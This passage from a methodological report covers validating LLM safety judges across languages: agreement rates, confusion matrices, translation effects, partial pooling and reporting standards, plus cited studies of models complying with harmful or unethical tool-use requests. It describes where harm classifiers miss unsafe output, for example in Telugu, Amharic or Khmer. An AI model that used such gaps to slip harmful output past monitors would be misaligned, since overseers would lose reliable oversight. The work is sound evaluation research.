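| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% | Jailbroken, 41.6% | 14 |
| Yoruba | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% | Deflected, 38.8% | 13 |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% | Deflected, 51.2% | 4 |
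| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% | Deflected, 63.2% | 36 |
| Average | 65.1% | 69.5% | 68.2% | – | – |

In Amharic, GPT-4.1 did no better than a program that labelled every response "deflected" would have. GPT-4.1 matched the human majority on 122 of the 214 responses that had one. The annotators' results list 158 of the 250 Amharic responses as deflected, a count that may include some or all of the 36 ties. Even if it includes all 36, the program would have matched the majority on the remaining 122. In Swahili, GPT-4.1 matched 79.8% of the human labels, while a program that always answered "refused" would have matched at most 64%.

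Akinode and colleagues don't publish a confusion matrix, so their agreement figures don't show which way the judges erred, but some of their other results suggest an answer. For four of the five models, they report GPT-4.1's labels on a set of 343 prompts written for African settings. The next table compares those labels with the human labels on the 50 validation prompts, averaged over the four models.

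| Label | Swahili, GPT-4.1 | Swahili, people | Amharic, GPT-4.1 | Amharic, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 65.6% | 58.0% | 43.4% | 14.5% |
| Deflected | 11.2% | 10.5% | 41.3% | 61.0% |
| Jailbroken | 23.3% | 31.5% | 15.3% | 24.5% |

The annotators and the judge, GPT-4.1, labelled responses to different sets of prompts, so small gaps between their refusal rates mean little. But the annotators used the same 50 prompts in both languages, and their refusal rate is close to the judge's in Swahili and 29 points below it in Amharic. Counting every tied Amharic response as a refusal would raise the human figure only to 28%. Using the benchmark's other two prompt sets would widen the gap, because GPT-4.1 found even more Amharic refusals there. GPT-4.1 therefore probably labelled many Amharic deflections as refusals, which would mean crediting safety training for answers that missed the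 point.

The direction is less certain for harmful compliance. In both languages, people found eight or nine percentage points more of it than the judge did, but the 50 prompts may have been more effective than the 343.

These errors also affect the study's comparison with English. By GPT-4.1's labels, the average refusal rate falls from 78.1% in English to 62.7% in the African languages, and deflection rises from 6.1% to 20.1%. If it overcounts refusals in some African languages, the real fall in refusals would be larger, but no one checked its English labels, so its errors there are unknown.

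### Disagreement rates and the direction of error

Government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) reports how often a third model, acting as judge, disagreed with human annotators. The tests took place before February 2025, so both models are old, but the participating bodies described the judge's errors in unusual detail.

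The disagreement rate was 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. It was 5% or less in Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili. These rates are hard to compare because some languages were tested with only part of the prompt set. The jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English language tested with them. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left them out, so the judge's task was easier in those languages.

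It is also unclear what counted as a disagreement. Annotators decided whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. In French, on the two datasets without jailbreak prompts, the judge and the annotators disagreed on acceptability in 3% of cases and on refusal in 8%. The headline rate of 8.3% is much closer to the refusal figure, so it may be a poor measure of how well the judge detected harm.

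The Japanese team published full confusion matrices for 400 responses from each model. Their "unacceptable" label is close to harmful compliance, since it covers responses that enable or encourage harm.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable responses, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses that the judge flagged | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses that the judge flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
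| Sensitivity | 50.6% | 36.7% |
| Unacceptable rate: judge / people | 10.3% / 20.3% | 2.8% / 7.5% |
| Non-refusal rate: judge / people | 83.3% / 62.0% | 62.5% / 44.0% |

The judge underestimated the harmful rate by half for one model and by nearly two thirds for the other. It also mislabelled many refusals as acceptable answers, including 85 of the 152 from Model 1. Its labels would therefore have made the models look safer than they were if an evaluator had published the unacceptable rate, and less safe if the evaluator had published the non-refusal rate.

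The Japanese team considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it raised no false alarms. But sensitivity matters most in a screening tool, and the judge missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable responses. The annotators could also see the judge's labels, which may help explain why they never overruled a flag, although they clearly did not copy every label.

Teams working in other languages found different patterns. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response. In Swahili, it labelled more responses as refusals than people did, but missed some that opened with the Swahili for "Sorry, I can't". It also flagged some harmless responses as unacceptable. Although the same judge produced the Japanese, Farsi and Swahili results, no single correction would fix them all.

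### Sixty-eight errors in one direction

Garg and colleagues' study of Indian languages, mentioned earlier for its clustered errors, shows how much the direction of errors can add. They measured whether models refuse more often when told they are being tested. Their judge, Gemma 4, labelled each response as a refusal, compliance or unusable text. One native speaker per language then marked 320 of its labels right or wrong.

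| Language | Agreement with native speaker | Kappa | Agreement with second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.6% | 0.91 | 93.4% |
| Kannada | 94.1% | 0.88 | 94.8% |
| Bengali | 93.4% | 0.87 | 93.6% |
| Tamil | 92.8% | 0.85 | 93.1% |
| Telugu | 78.8% | 0.56 | 93.9% |

In Telugu, all 68 disagreements were responses that the judge had labelled refusals and the reviewer considered compliance. If the errors had fallen evenly on both sides, the refusal rate would still have been correct. Instead, the judge's rate was 21 points too high by the reviewer's standard. The published agreement and kappa imply that the judge found about 150 refusals among the 320 responses and the reviewer about 80. With compliance as the positive class, that is a sensitivity of roughly 71% and a specificity of 100%. (Half of the prompts were benign, so compliance here includes harmless answers.)

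Under the plain prompt, the judge's labels show Gemma 3 refusing 91.5% of harmful requests in Telugu, 93.0% in Kannada and 71.9% in English, so the model seems much safer in both Indian languages. The native review supports the Kannada figure but makes the Telugu one doubtful, because the reviewer classed nearly half of the judge's Telugu refusals in the sample as compliance. The pooled agreement of 90.9% across the five languages would, on its own, have supported both figures equally.

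The Telugu evidence doesn't conclusively show that the judge is at fault. The 320 labels cover only 16 prompts, each answered by four models under five versions of the opening instruction. Four of those prompts account for 46 of the disagreements. On the other 12, the judge agreed with the reviewer 90.8% of the time, not far below the other languages. A poor translation of the four prompts or one person's strict reading of the rules could have caused the disagreements. The judge's instructions count any response without substantive help as a refusal, but the reviewer may have labelled vague or confused answers as compliance because they contained no refusal. A second Telugu reader could settle this by reading the 46 responses.

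### Why judges do worse in some languages

Vij and colleagues found that models often avoid a direct "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where it can seem impolite. English refusals tended to begin with "I cannot", while Farsi ones began with an explanation or offered a legal alternative without stating a refusal. A judge that relies on the opening words will miss these refusals, and it can also miss harmful compliance. The most common reason for disagreement across languages was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted because of the warning. In one Telugu case, the judge accepted step-by-step advice on a deepfake advertising campaign because the advice ended with a short section on ethics.

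A model that barely understands a language produces incoherent answers that are neither refusals nor help, and these are the hardest to label. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models to write English summaries of harmful requests. Four small open models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. An automated audit then sorted the answers that the judge had labelled non-harmful. For the small models, 70.1% of these were refusals when the request was in English, compared with 27.3% when it was in Igbo. Most of the rest were failed answers.

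If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of refusals and 20% of failed answers in every language, its specificity with this mix would be 93.4% for English requests and 85.0% for Igbo ones. No human checked the audit, so the mix is approximate, but the difference between the languages is large.

Akinode and colleagues suggest that the Ge'ez script explains Amharic's low agreement, since Amharic has more resources than several languages that did better. Their evidence can't separate script from other causes, because Amharic is the only language in their study without a Latin alphabet. It also had the most deflections and three-way ties. Results from Garg and colleagues suggest that a non-Latin script isn't enough to cause low agreement. Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Kannada all use non-Latin scripts, and agreement with native speakers was above 92% in each. Their task was easier, with only two main labels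 and many benign prompts, but it was equally easy in Telugu, where agreement was lower.

Models often don't answer in the language of the prompt. In the joint test, certain models gave 62% of their responses to one set of Japanese prompts in English, and one model answered over 75% of Telugu prompts in English. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. A judge's figure for Telugu may therefore mostly measure its performance on English responses, in which case the figure will stop applying once a newer model starts answering in Telugu. Evaluators can avoid this by recording the language of each response and each prompt.

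Akinode and colleagues showed their annotators the original English prompt next to its translation, but showed the judge only the translation. Some of the disagreement between them may come from requests that only the judge misread. Giving the judge the English prompt too would take almost no extra work, but the study didn't test this.

Human labels are more uncertain in some languages than in others. All three annotators chose different labels for 14.4% of Amharic responses, compared with 1.6% of Igbo ones. In the joint test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. Low agreement in such languages is partly due to the labels being hard for anyone to apply. That isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 did almost as badly in Igbo as in Amharic, even though the Igbo annotators nearly always reached a majority.

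### A judge checked in Portuguese and used in Hindi

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 models would carry out unethical workplace requests, such as filtering out female job applicants, when given software tools to do so. The researchers wrote 108 scenarios in Portuguese and had Claude translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. OpenAI's o4-mini judged the results. One Portuguese-speaking author labelled 83 Portuguese cases and agreed with the judge on 74 of them (89.2%, Wilson interval 80.7% to 94.2%). The researchers report no such check in the other four languages.

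One of their main findings is that when the instructions told models to act ethically, 14 of the 30 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 less often, and 12 at the same rate. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treats the judge's labels as correct. If the judge had lower specificity in Hindi, the same pattern could appear even if the models behaved the same way in both languages.

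The study's design limits this risk. The judge's verdict mattered only if the model had used a tool that could change something and had supplied real inputs, which happened in 16,822 of 194,400 trials. The published rates imply that the judge called about 95% of those actions harmful and so excluded fewer than 900. Most of the variation in the published rates must therefore come from how often models acted, which a program can count without a judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful rate was 1.23% in English and 40.22% in Hindi. Judge errors alone could explain that gap only if the judge had wrongly flagged about 39% of harmless Hindi trials, which is hard to believe.

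Smaller gaps between languages are less reliable. Across all models, the harmful rate under the ethical instructions was only 2.76%, so a difference of one or two points between the judge's false-positive rates in two languages could decide which language looks worse. No one has checked whether the actions in Hindi were as harmful as those in Portuguese. Some could have been defensive, such as a message alerting the compliance department, and the judge would have had to recognise this in Hindi. A native speaker could check by reading 100 of the Hindi actions that the judge flagged.

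### Adding a second judge

Evaluators who can't find native speakers often compare two judges instead. Bonás and colleagues did this with judges from two other companies on 607 cases and found good agreement (Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to several labellers, was 0.78). They point out that judges who agree may still share errors.

The Telugu results show that this is a practical concern. Garg and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-6 Luna, label 1,200 responses in each language. It agreed with the first judge on 93.9% of Telugu responses, almost the same as in the other languages, so the comparison gave no sign of a problem. At that rate, the two judges would have disagreed on about 20 of the 320 reviewed responses. Even if the second judge was right in every disagreement, it would have caught fewer than a third of the 68 errors.

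Replacing the judge helps somewhat. In the African languages, switching from GPT-4.1 to Opus 5 raised agreement by 9.3 points in Igbo but lowered it by 7.8 in Swahili. Gemini 3.5 had the highest agreement in Amharic, Hausa and Chichewa, Opus 5 in Igbo and Yoruba, and GPT-4.1 in Swahili. An evaluator could use a different judge for each language, but choosing the judges requires human labels in each language. It also makes the best scores slightly inflated, as choosing between prompts does.

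Two judges are more useful for deciding which responses people should read. Disagreement between them in a given language is a warning sign, but agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Translating responses before judging

Judges are usually best in English, but translating responses into English before judging them can change their labels. In a study of models that fetch web pages, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses in the original language and again after machine translation into English. For the languages with fewer resources, the two labels matched on 72.4% to 94.7% of responses, depending on the condition. When the researchers added a second translation service for Igbo and Swahili, all three labels matched on only 60.3% to 85.5% of responses.

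These figures measure how often the original and translated labels agree, not how often they are correct. Native speakers checked 400 responses in each of English, Chinese and Hindi, and gave exactly the same score as the judge on a five-point scale for 85%, 81% and 78% of them, respectively. No native speakers checked harmfulness in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole, so when the original and translated labels differed, nobody knew which was right.

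The label changes caused by translation partly cancelled out in the overall rates. For four commercial models, requiring answers in the language of the web page instead of English raised the harmful rate from 50.3% to 57.4%. When GPT-4o judged English translations of the answers in the page's language, that rate was 56.3% instead of 57.4%. Translation therefore barely affected the main comparison, although it may have changed many individual labels.

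Translation can also remove the evidence that a judge needs. In one example from Vij and colleagues, a model answered a question about a private person's family in Telugu that the annotators found incomprehensible. The estimated English translation reads like a slightly odd biography of a film star, so a judge that saw only the translation might label a failed answer as a real one. In the Malay prompts for the same exercise, the word for "forge" became the more neutral "copy", and this small shift in meaning changed how a model responded.

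A translator with safety training may also refuse to translate harmful text. Garg and colleagues had to drop a prompt because Claude would not translate it into Hindi, and Akinode and colleagues used an open model for Yoruba partly because commercial models had high refusal rates. Harmful responses usually contain more dangerous detail than the prompts that elicited them. If the translator refuses or softens them, the judge will miss positive cases and its sensitivity will fall.

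An evaluator who already has human labels in a language can easily test whether translation helps by running the judge on the original and translated versions of the same responses. Only the responses whose judge labels change matter. If translation corrects 12 wrong labels and makes 3 right ones wrong, it has probably helped. Evaluators should count harmful and harmless responses separately, because translation could make refusals easier to recognise, which would raise specificity, but also lower sensitivity.

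### Partial pooling

Few evaluators can afford hundreds of human labels in every language. Pooling all the labels into one figure hides the differences, while separate figures from small samples are very noisy. *Partial pooling* is a statistical compromise that moves each language's figure towards the average, by more when the language has fewer labels. For a rate such as specificity, the simplest version is

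$$\tilde r_l = w_l\,r_l + (1-w_l)\,\bar r \qquad w_l = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

Here $r_l$ is the rate measured in language $l$, $\bar r$ is the average over languages, $\sigma_l^2$ is the sampling variance of $r_l$, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates between languages. If the true rates differ a lot, $\tau^2$ is large and the estimate for each language stays close to its measured rate. If the measured differences are no larger than chance would produce, $\tau^2$ is close to zero and the estimate for every language is close to the average.

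For example, GPT-4.1's agreement figures for the six African languages vary much more than chance would explain, with an estimated $\tau$ of about 8 percentage points. The next table shows the pooled figures for the study's roughly 240 labels per language, and for a hypothetical sample of 20 per language with the same rates. It treats the labels as independent.

| Language | Own figure | Pooled, about 240 labels | Pooled, 20 labels |
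|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 77.9% | 70.5% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 58.0% | 62.2% |

Pooling hardly changes anything with 240 labels, but with 20 it shrinks the gap between the languages from 23 points to 8. On average over many languages, the pooled figures will be closer to the truth than raw figures from 20 labels. But for the languages at the extremes, the pooled figures will tend to be too close to the average, which makes the worst ones look better than they are.

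This is a serious drawback for a safety evaluation, where the worst language is often the one that matters. The four Indian languages with agreement above 92% would have pulled up the estimate from a small Telugu sample, even though the Telugu errors were of a different kind. The method assumes that the evaluator has no reason in advance to expect one language to be worse than the others. If the evaluator knows that a model deflects often in Amharic, a better version pulls the Amharic estimate towards those for languages with similar deflection rates instead of towards the overall average. Sensitivity and specificity also need to be pooled separately.

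Partial pooling can give a range for a language with no labelled data. Based on the six African languages, GPT-4.1's agreement in a seventh could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 82%, and the real range is wider because six languages are so few. The calculation requires labels in several languages, because $\tau^2$ measures the spread between them. An evaluator who has checked a judge only in Portuguese can't estimate that spread, so they can't put a range on the judge's error rates in Hindi or Mandarin.

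## What a validation report should contain

Several of the confusion matrices above were reconstructed from rounded percentages because the papers did not include the counts. An evaluator can spare readers that work by publishing nine items, which fit on a page or two.

### Nine items and the reasons for them

1. The definition of each label, with the rules for partial help, help that doesn't work and deflections. The same response can be harmful under one definition and harmless under another.

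2. How the evaluator sampled the responses: how many were available in each group and how many came from each. Readers need these numbers to undo any oversampling. For *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, the researchers checked equal numbers of the attacks that their judge had called successes and failures. People agreed with the final judge on 98% of them, and every error was a false success. Because the sampling is clear, a reader can work out that precision was about 96% and that the 98% is not the judge's accuracy in the evaluation.

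3. Who labelled the responses, what they could see, and how well they agreed. An annotator's stated confidence is no substitute for a second annotator. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one person labelled 200 responses and marked 199 of the labels as high confidence, so the ratings did little to identify the doubtful cases.

4. The full matrix in counts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives its judge a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%. These are 10 and 26 errors, each divided by all 270 responses in the sample. Under the usual definitions, which divide by the harmless and the harmful responses separately, both rates are about 13%. Readers can discover this only because the paper also gives the precision and the number of matches.

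5. Sensitivity, specificity and precision with intervals, for each label if there are more than two. Accuracy can hide missed harm, and a rate without an interval can hide a sample of four.

6. The same figures for each language, and for any other groups the evaluator compares. If a group is too small, the report should give its counts and leave out the rates. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* warns that its 200 labels are too few for reliable figures on individual categories of harm.

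7. The judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and the dates of use. Rewording a prompt nearly tripled one model's harmful rate in Zhang's experiment. A model name may not be enough, because companies can update the model behind it. Zhou and colleagues received no version identifier from the providers of two models they tested, so they tied their results to the date of the queries.

8. The number of missing verdicts and how the evaluator treated them. Bonás and colleagues left 32 malformed outputs out of their rates and did not count them as refusals. Even a few cases can matter. Zhou and colleagues found that scoring ten empty responses as non-refusals would have inflated two of their main differences, each about five percentage points, by 1.0 and 1.5 points. Each rate also needs a stated denominator. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), a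 response without a verdict from one judge drops out only of the comparisons that involve that judge.

9. The corrected rate beside the raw one, with the method of correction. The raw rate lets readers compare the result with older work, and the gap between the two shows how much depends on the correction.

### A worked report with 600 labels

Suppose an evaluator sends a model the same 2,000 harmful requests in English, Turkish and Khmer, and collects one response per request in each language. (All figures in this example are invented.) The judge flags 120 responses in English, 160 in Turkish and 300 in Khmer. It returns no verdict on another 20 Khmer responses.

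The budget covers 600 labels. The evaluator reserves 120 for second opinions, 40 in each language, which leaves 480 labels, one per response. The evaluator groups the responses by the judge's verdict, divides the 480 labels among the groups, and draws responses at random within each group.

| Language | Flagged: read / total | Not flagged: read / total | No verdict: read / total | Second labels | Labels used |
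|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 / 120 | 100 / 1,880 | – | 40 | 190 |
| Turkish | 50 / 160 | 100 / 1,840 | – | 40 | 190 |
| Khmer | 60 / 300 | 100 / 1,680 | 20 / 20 | 40 | 220 |

Each language gets a similar number of labels because each needs its own figures. Most labels go to unflagged responses because each labeled one represents 17 to 19 responses, while each labeled flagged response represents only two to five. A split of about 30 flagged and 120 unflagged responses would have been best for estimating the corrected English rate alone, but the evaluator moved 20 labels from the unflagged group to the flagged group to get a usable estimate of precision.

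Two native speakers of each language assign labels without seeing the judge's verdicts. They settle their disagreements before anyone compares their labels with the judge's. The final counts are as follows.

| Final human label | English | Turkish | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| Flagged, not harmful | 10 | 15 | 36 |
| Not flagged, harmful | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Not flagged, not harmful | 99 | 98 | 96 |
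| No verdict, harmful | – | – | 5 |
| No verdict, not harmful | – | – | 15 |

The corrected rates use the reweighting described earlier. In Khmer, the flagged group contains an estimated 300 × 24/60 = 120 harmful responses and the unflagged group 1,680 × 4/100 = 67.2. The 5 harmful responses found among those with missing verdicts need no scaling. The estimated total is 192.2 out of 2,000, or 9.6%. The next table gives all the rates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

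| | English | Turkish | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 6.0% | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| Corrected rate | 5.7% (4.5% to 10.0%) | 7.4% (5.4% to 12.2%) | 9.6% (6.5% to 15.0%) |
| Precision | 80.0% (66.3% to 90.0%) | 70.0% (55.4% to 82.1%) | 40.0% (27.6% to 53.5%) |
| Sensitivity | 83.6% (48.1% to 99.5%) | 75.3% (45.8% to 96.2%) | 64.1% (40.1% to 87.0%) |
| Specificity | 98.7% (97.9% to 99.4%) | 97.4% (96.2% to 98.4%) | 90.0% (88.0% to 92.0%) |
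| Annotators' agreement on "harmful" | 95% | 86% | 67% |

The raw Khmer rate, sensitivity and specificity exclude the 20 responses without a verdict. Counting those responses as harmless would give a raw rate of 15.0%, and counting them as harmful would give 16.0%. The precision intervals are exact. To calculate the interval for the corrected rate, the evaluator multiplies the distance from the estimate to the exact limit in each group by that group's share of responses, then takes the square root of the sum of the squared results. The evaluator uses the same method on the logarithms of ratios to calculate the sensitivity and specificity intervals.

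By the raw rates, the model is two and a half times as likely to give harmful help in Khmer as in English, a gap of 9.2 points. After correction, the gap is 3.9 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 9.4. Most of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged responses. The only harmful response found among the unflagged English ones is weighted to represent 18.8 responses, and without it the English rate would be 4.8%. Even with 600 labels, sensitivity is poorly known in every language. An evaluator who cared mainly about missed harm would have to read far more unflagged responses.

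The evaluator could state the result in one sentence:

> Of 2,000 responses in each language, an estimated 5.7% gave harmful help in English (95% interval 4.5% to 10.0%), 7.4% in Turkish (5.4% to 12.2%) and 9.6% in Khmer (6.5% to 15.0%). These labels are not enough to show whether the rates differ.

The sentence does not apply to other prompts or real users. The intervals also depend on the human labels being correct, an assumption that is least safe in Khmer, where the two annotators often disagreed about what was harmful.

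### What carries over from medicine

Medical researchers have had such a list since 2003, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy). Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues revised it in *STARD 2015* (2015) into 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. Much of the list applies directly to judges. Bossuyt and colleagues note that sensitivity and specificity vary between settings in medicine too.

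| STARD item | Counterpart for a judge |
|---|---|
| Random, consecutive or convenience sample (9) | How the evaluator drew the responses |
| Test and reference standard in replicable detail (10a, 10b) | Judge's version and prompt, and the human labelling guide |
| Cut-offs, and whether researchers fixed them in advance (12a, 12b) | Score at which the judge flags, and the rule for partial compliance |
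| What the assessors knew (13a, 13b) | Whether annotators could see the judge's label |
| Indeterminate and missing results (15, 16) | Uncertain human labels and missing verdicts |
| Intended sample size and the reason for it (18) | Number of labels planned for each class and language |
| Severity of disease, and other diagnoses among the healthy (21a, 21b) | Full or partial compliance, and refusals or deflections among the negatives |
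| Cross tabulation, and estimates with their precision (23, 24) | Confusion matrix, and rates with intervals |

Safety evaluators rarely report anything like items 21a and 21b, even though the share of deflections affects specificity.

Two items don't fit classifier validation well. Under item 22, researchers report the time between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment in between, because a patient's condition can change. A stored response doesn't change, although the judge may if its developer updates it. Item 25 covers harm to patients from the testing. The nearest equivalent is distress among people who read violent or abusive text.

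STARD also lacks some things that a safety evaluation needs. It has no item on agreement between the people who applied the reference standard. Differences between languages would come under a general item on variability (17). STARD also doesn't require a corrected rate, because it is meant to describe the test, not to estimate how common the disease is.

Researchers don't always follow a reporting checklist. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Requiring the checklist seems to help. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory* found that 56% of the 2015 articles it examined from the journal *Radiology* stated how they had sampled patients, compared with 93% in 2019, when the journal required STARD. However, the comparison covers only 66 articles,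 and other habits may also have changed over those years.

### What the laboratories publish

AI companies describe their safety tests in system cards, documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a "harmless response rate" for harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate is 94.67% (± 0.73%) for the model alone and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the instructions it receives on claude.ai. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately conservative and that many flagged responses discouraged drug use but still included procedural detail. Policy experts also read transcripts in each area.

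These details give some idea of the definition and suggest that the grader is more likely to flag too much than too little. But the section on harmful requests does not identify the grader, state the number of responses, compare the grader's labels with human ones or give a rate for each language. It refers readers to the previous card for a description of the method, and that card refers them to the one before.

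The missing comparison matters most for the best result, the 0.47% of responses that the grader flagged on claude.ai. False positives can't exceed total flags, so the grader's specificity on these responses was about 99.5% or better. But the low rate doesn't limit how many harmful responses the grader missed. If it caught half of them and had no false positives, the true rate would be 0.94%.

The figures can also change between cards. In July, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 gave Claude Fable 5 a harmless rate of 98.51% on claude.ai. The September card gives the same model 99.54%, so the implied harmful rate fell by more than two thirds, and the published margins don't come close to overlapping. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine evaluation updates but doesn't specify what changed here. If it graded the same few hundred responses with both the July and September graders,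 readers could tell whether the grader was responsible.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of responses that its safety policies allow, on conversations chosen to be difficult. It warns that error rates on these conversations are not typical of ordinary use, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. It gives 95% intervals for one set of jailbreak tests. The card names the grading model, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, for some tests of GPT-6 Astra's own conduct, but the section on harmful requests doesn't name the grader or report a check against human labels.

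Either company may have validated its graders thoroughly, but readers can't tell from these sections. Outside evaluators have shown that fuller reporting is possible. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives false positive and false negative rates from 600 human-labelled responses, broken down by model and type of harm.

### Cost, secrecy and stronger judges

At the earlier pace of 40 responses in an hour or two, 600 labels take 15 to 30 hours, and native speakers or weapons specialists may be hard to find. That is an obstacle for a small research group but a minor expense for a company that releases a frontier model. Anthropic's experts already read transcripts. If they drew some at random and labelled each one before seeing the grader's label, the same reading would produce a validation sample. An evaluator can also reuse the labels to validate a new judge,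 provided nobody tuned that judge on the same responses. If the budget covers only one language, the evaluator can at least mark the others as unvalidated.

The second objection is that the responses may contain dangerous instructions. Most of the report can be published without them, because a confusion matrix is four numbers. Zhou and colleagues, whose audit comes closest to a complete report, published the judges' labels, both annotators' original ratings and the code to reproduce their analysis, but the full prompts and responses are available only from them. Without the responses, outsiders can't check whether the labels are right. A company could let a government institute or a contracted auditor relabel a random sample and publish only the agreement between the two sets of labels.

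Secrecy is easier to justify when a company also uses the grader to block harmful responses in its live product. If the company published a low sensitivity for Khmer, attackers would know to use Khmer. The company could reasonably give the figures for each language to an auditor and publish only a pooled matrix, as long as it says so.

Developers still need to validate newer judges, which are not reliably better at this task. In the six African languages discussed earlier, Claude Opus 5 did only slightly better on average than the much older GPT-4.1. A better judge needs a smaller correction, but proving that it is better takes more labels. By the earlier calculation, showing that specificity is above 99% takes about five times as many labels as showing that it is above 95%. Evaluators need that extra precision because the models they test are improving too. When a model gives harmful help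 in 0.5% of responses, a judge with a specificity of 99% produces about two false positives for every harmful response.

A judge could eventually become more accurate than the annotators, and most of their disagreements would then be human mistakes. Evaluators would have to give the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements to experts who can't see which label came from the judge. This would require fewer but more skilled readers.
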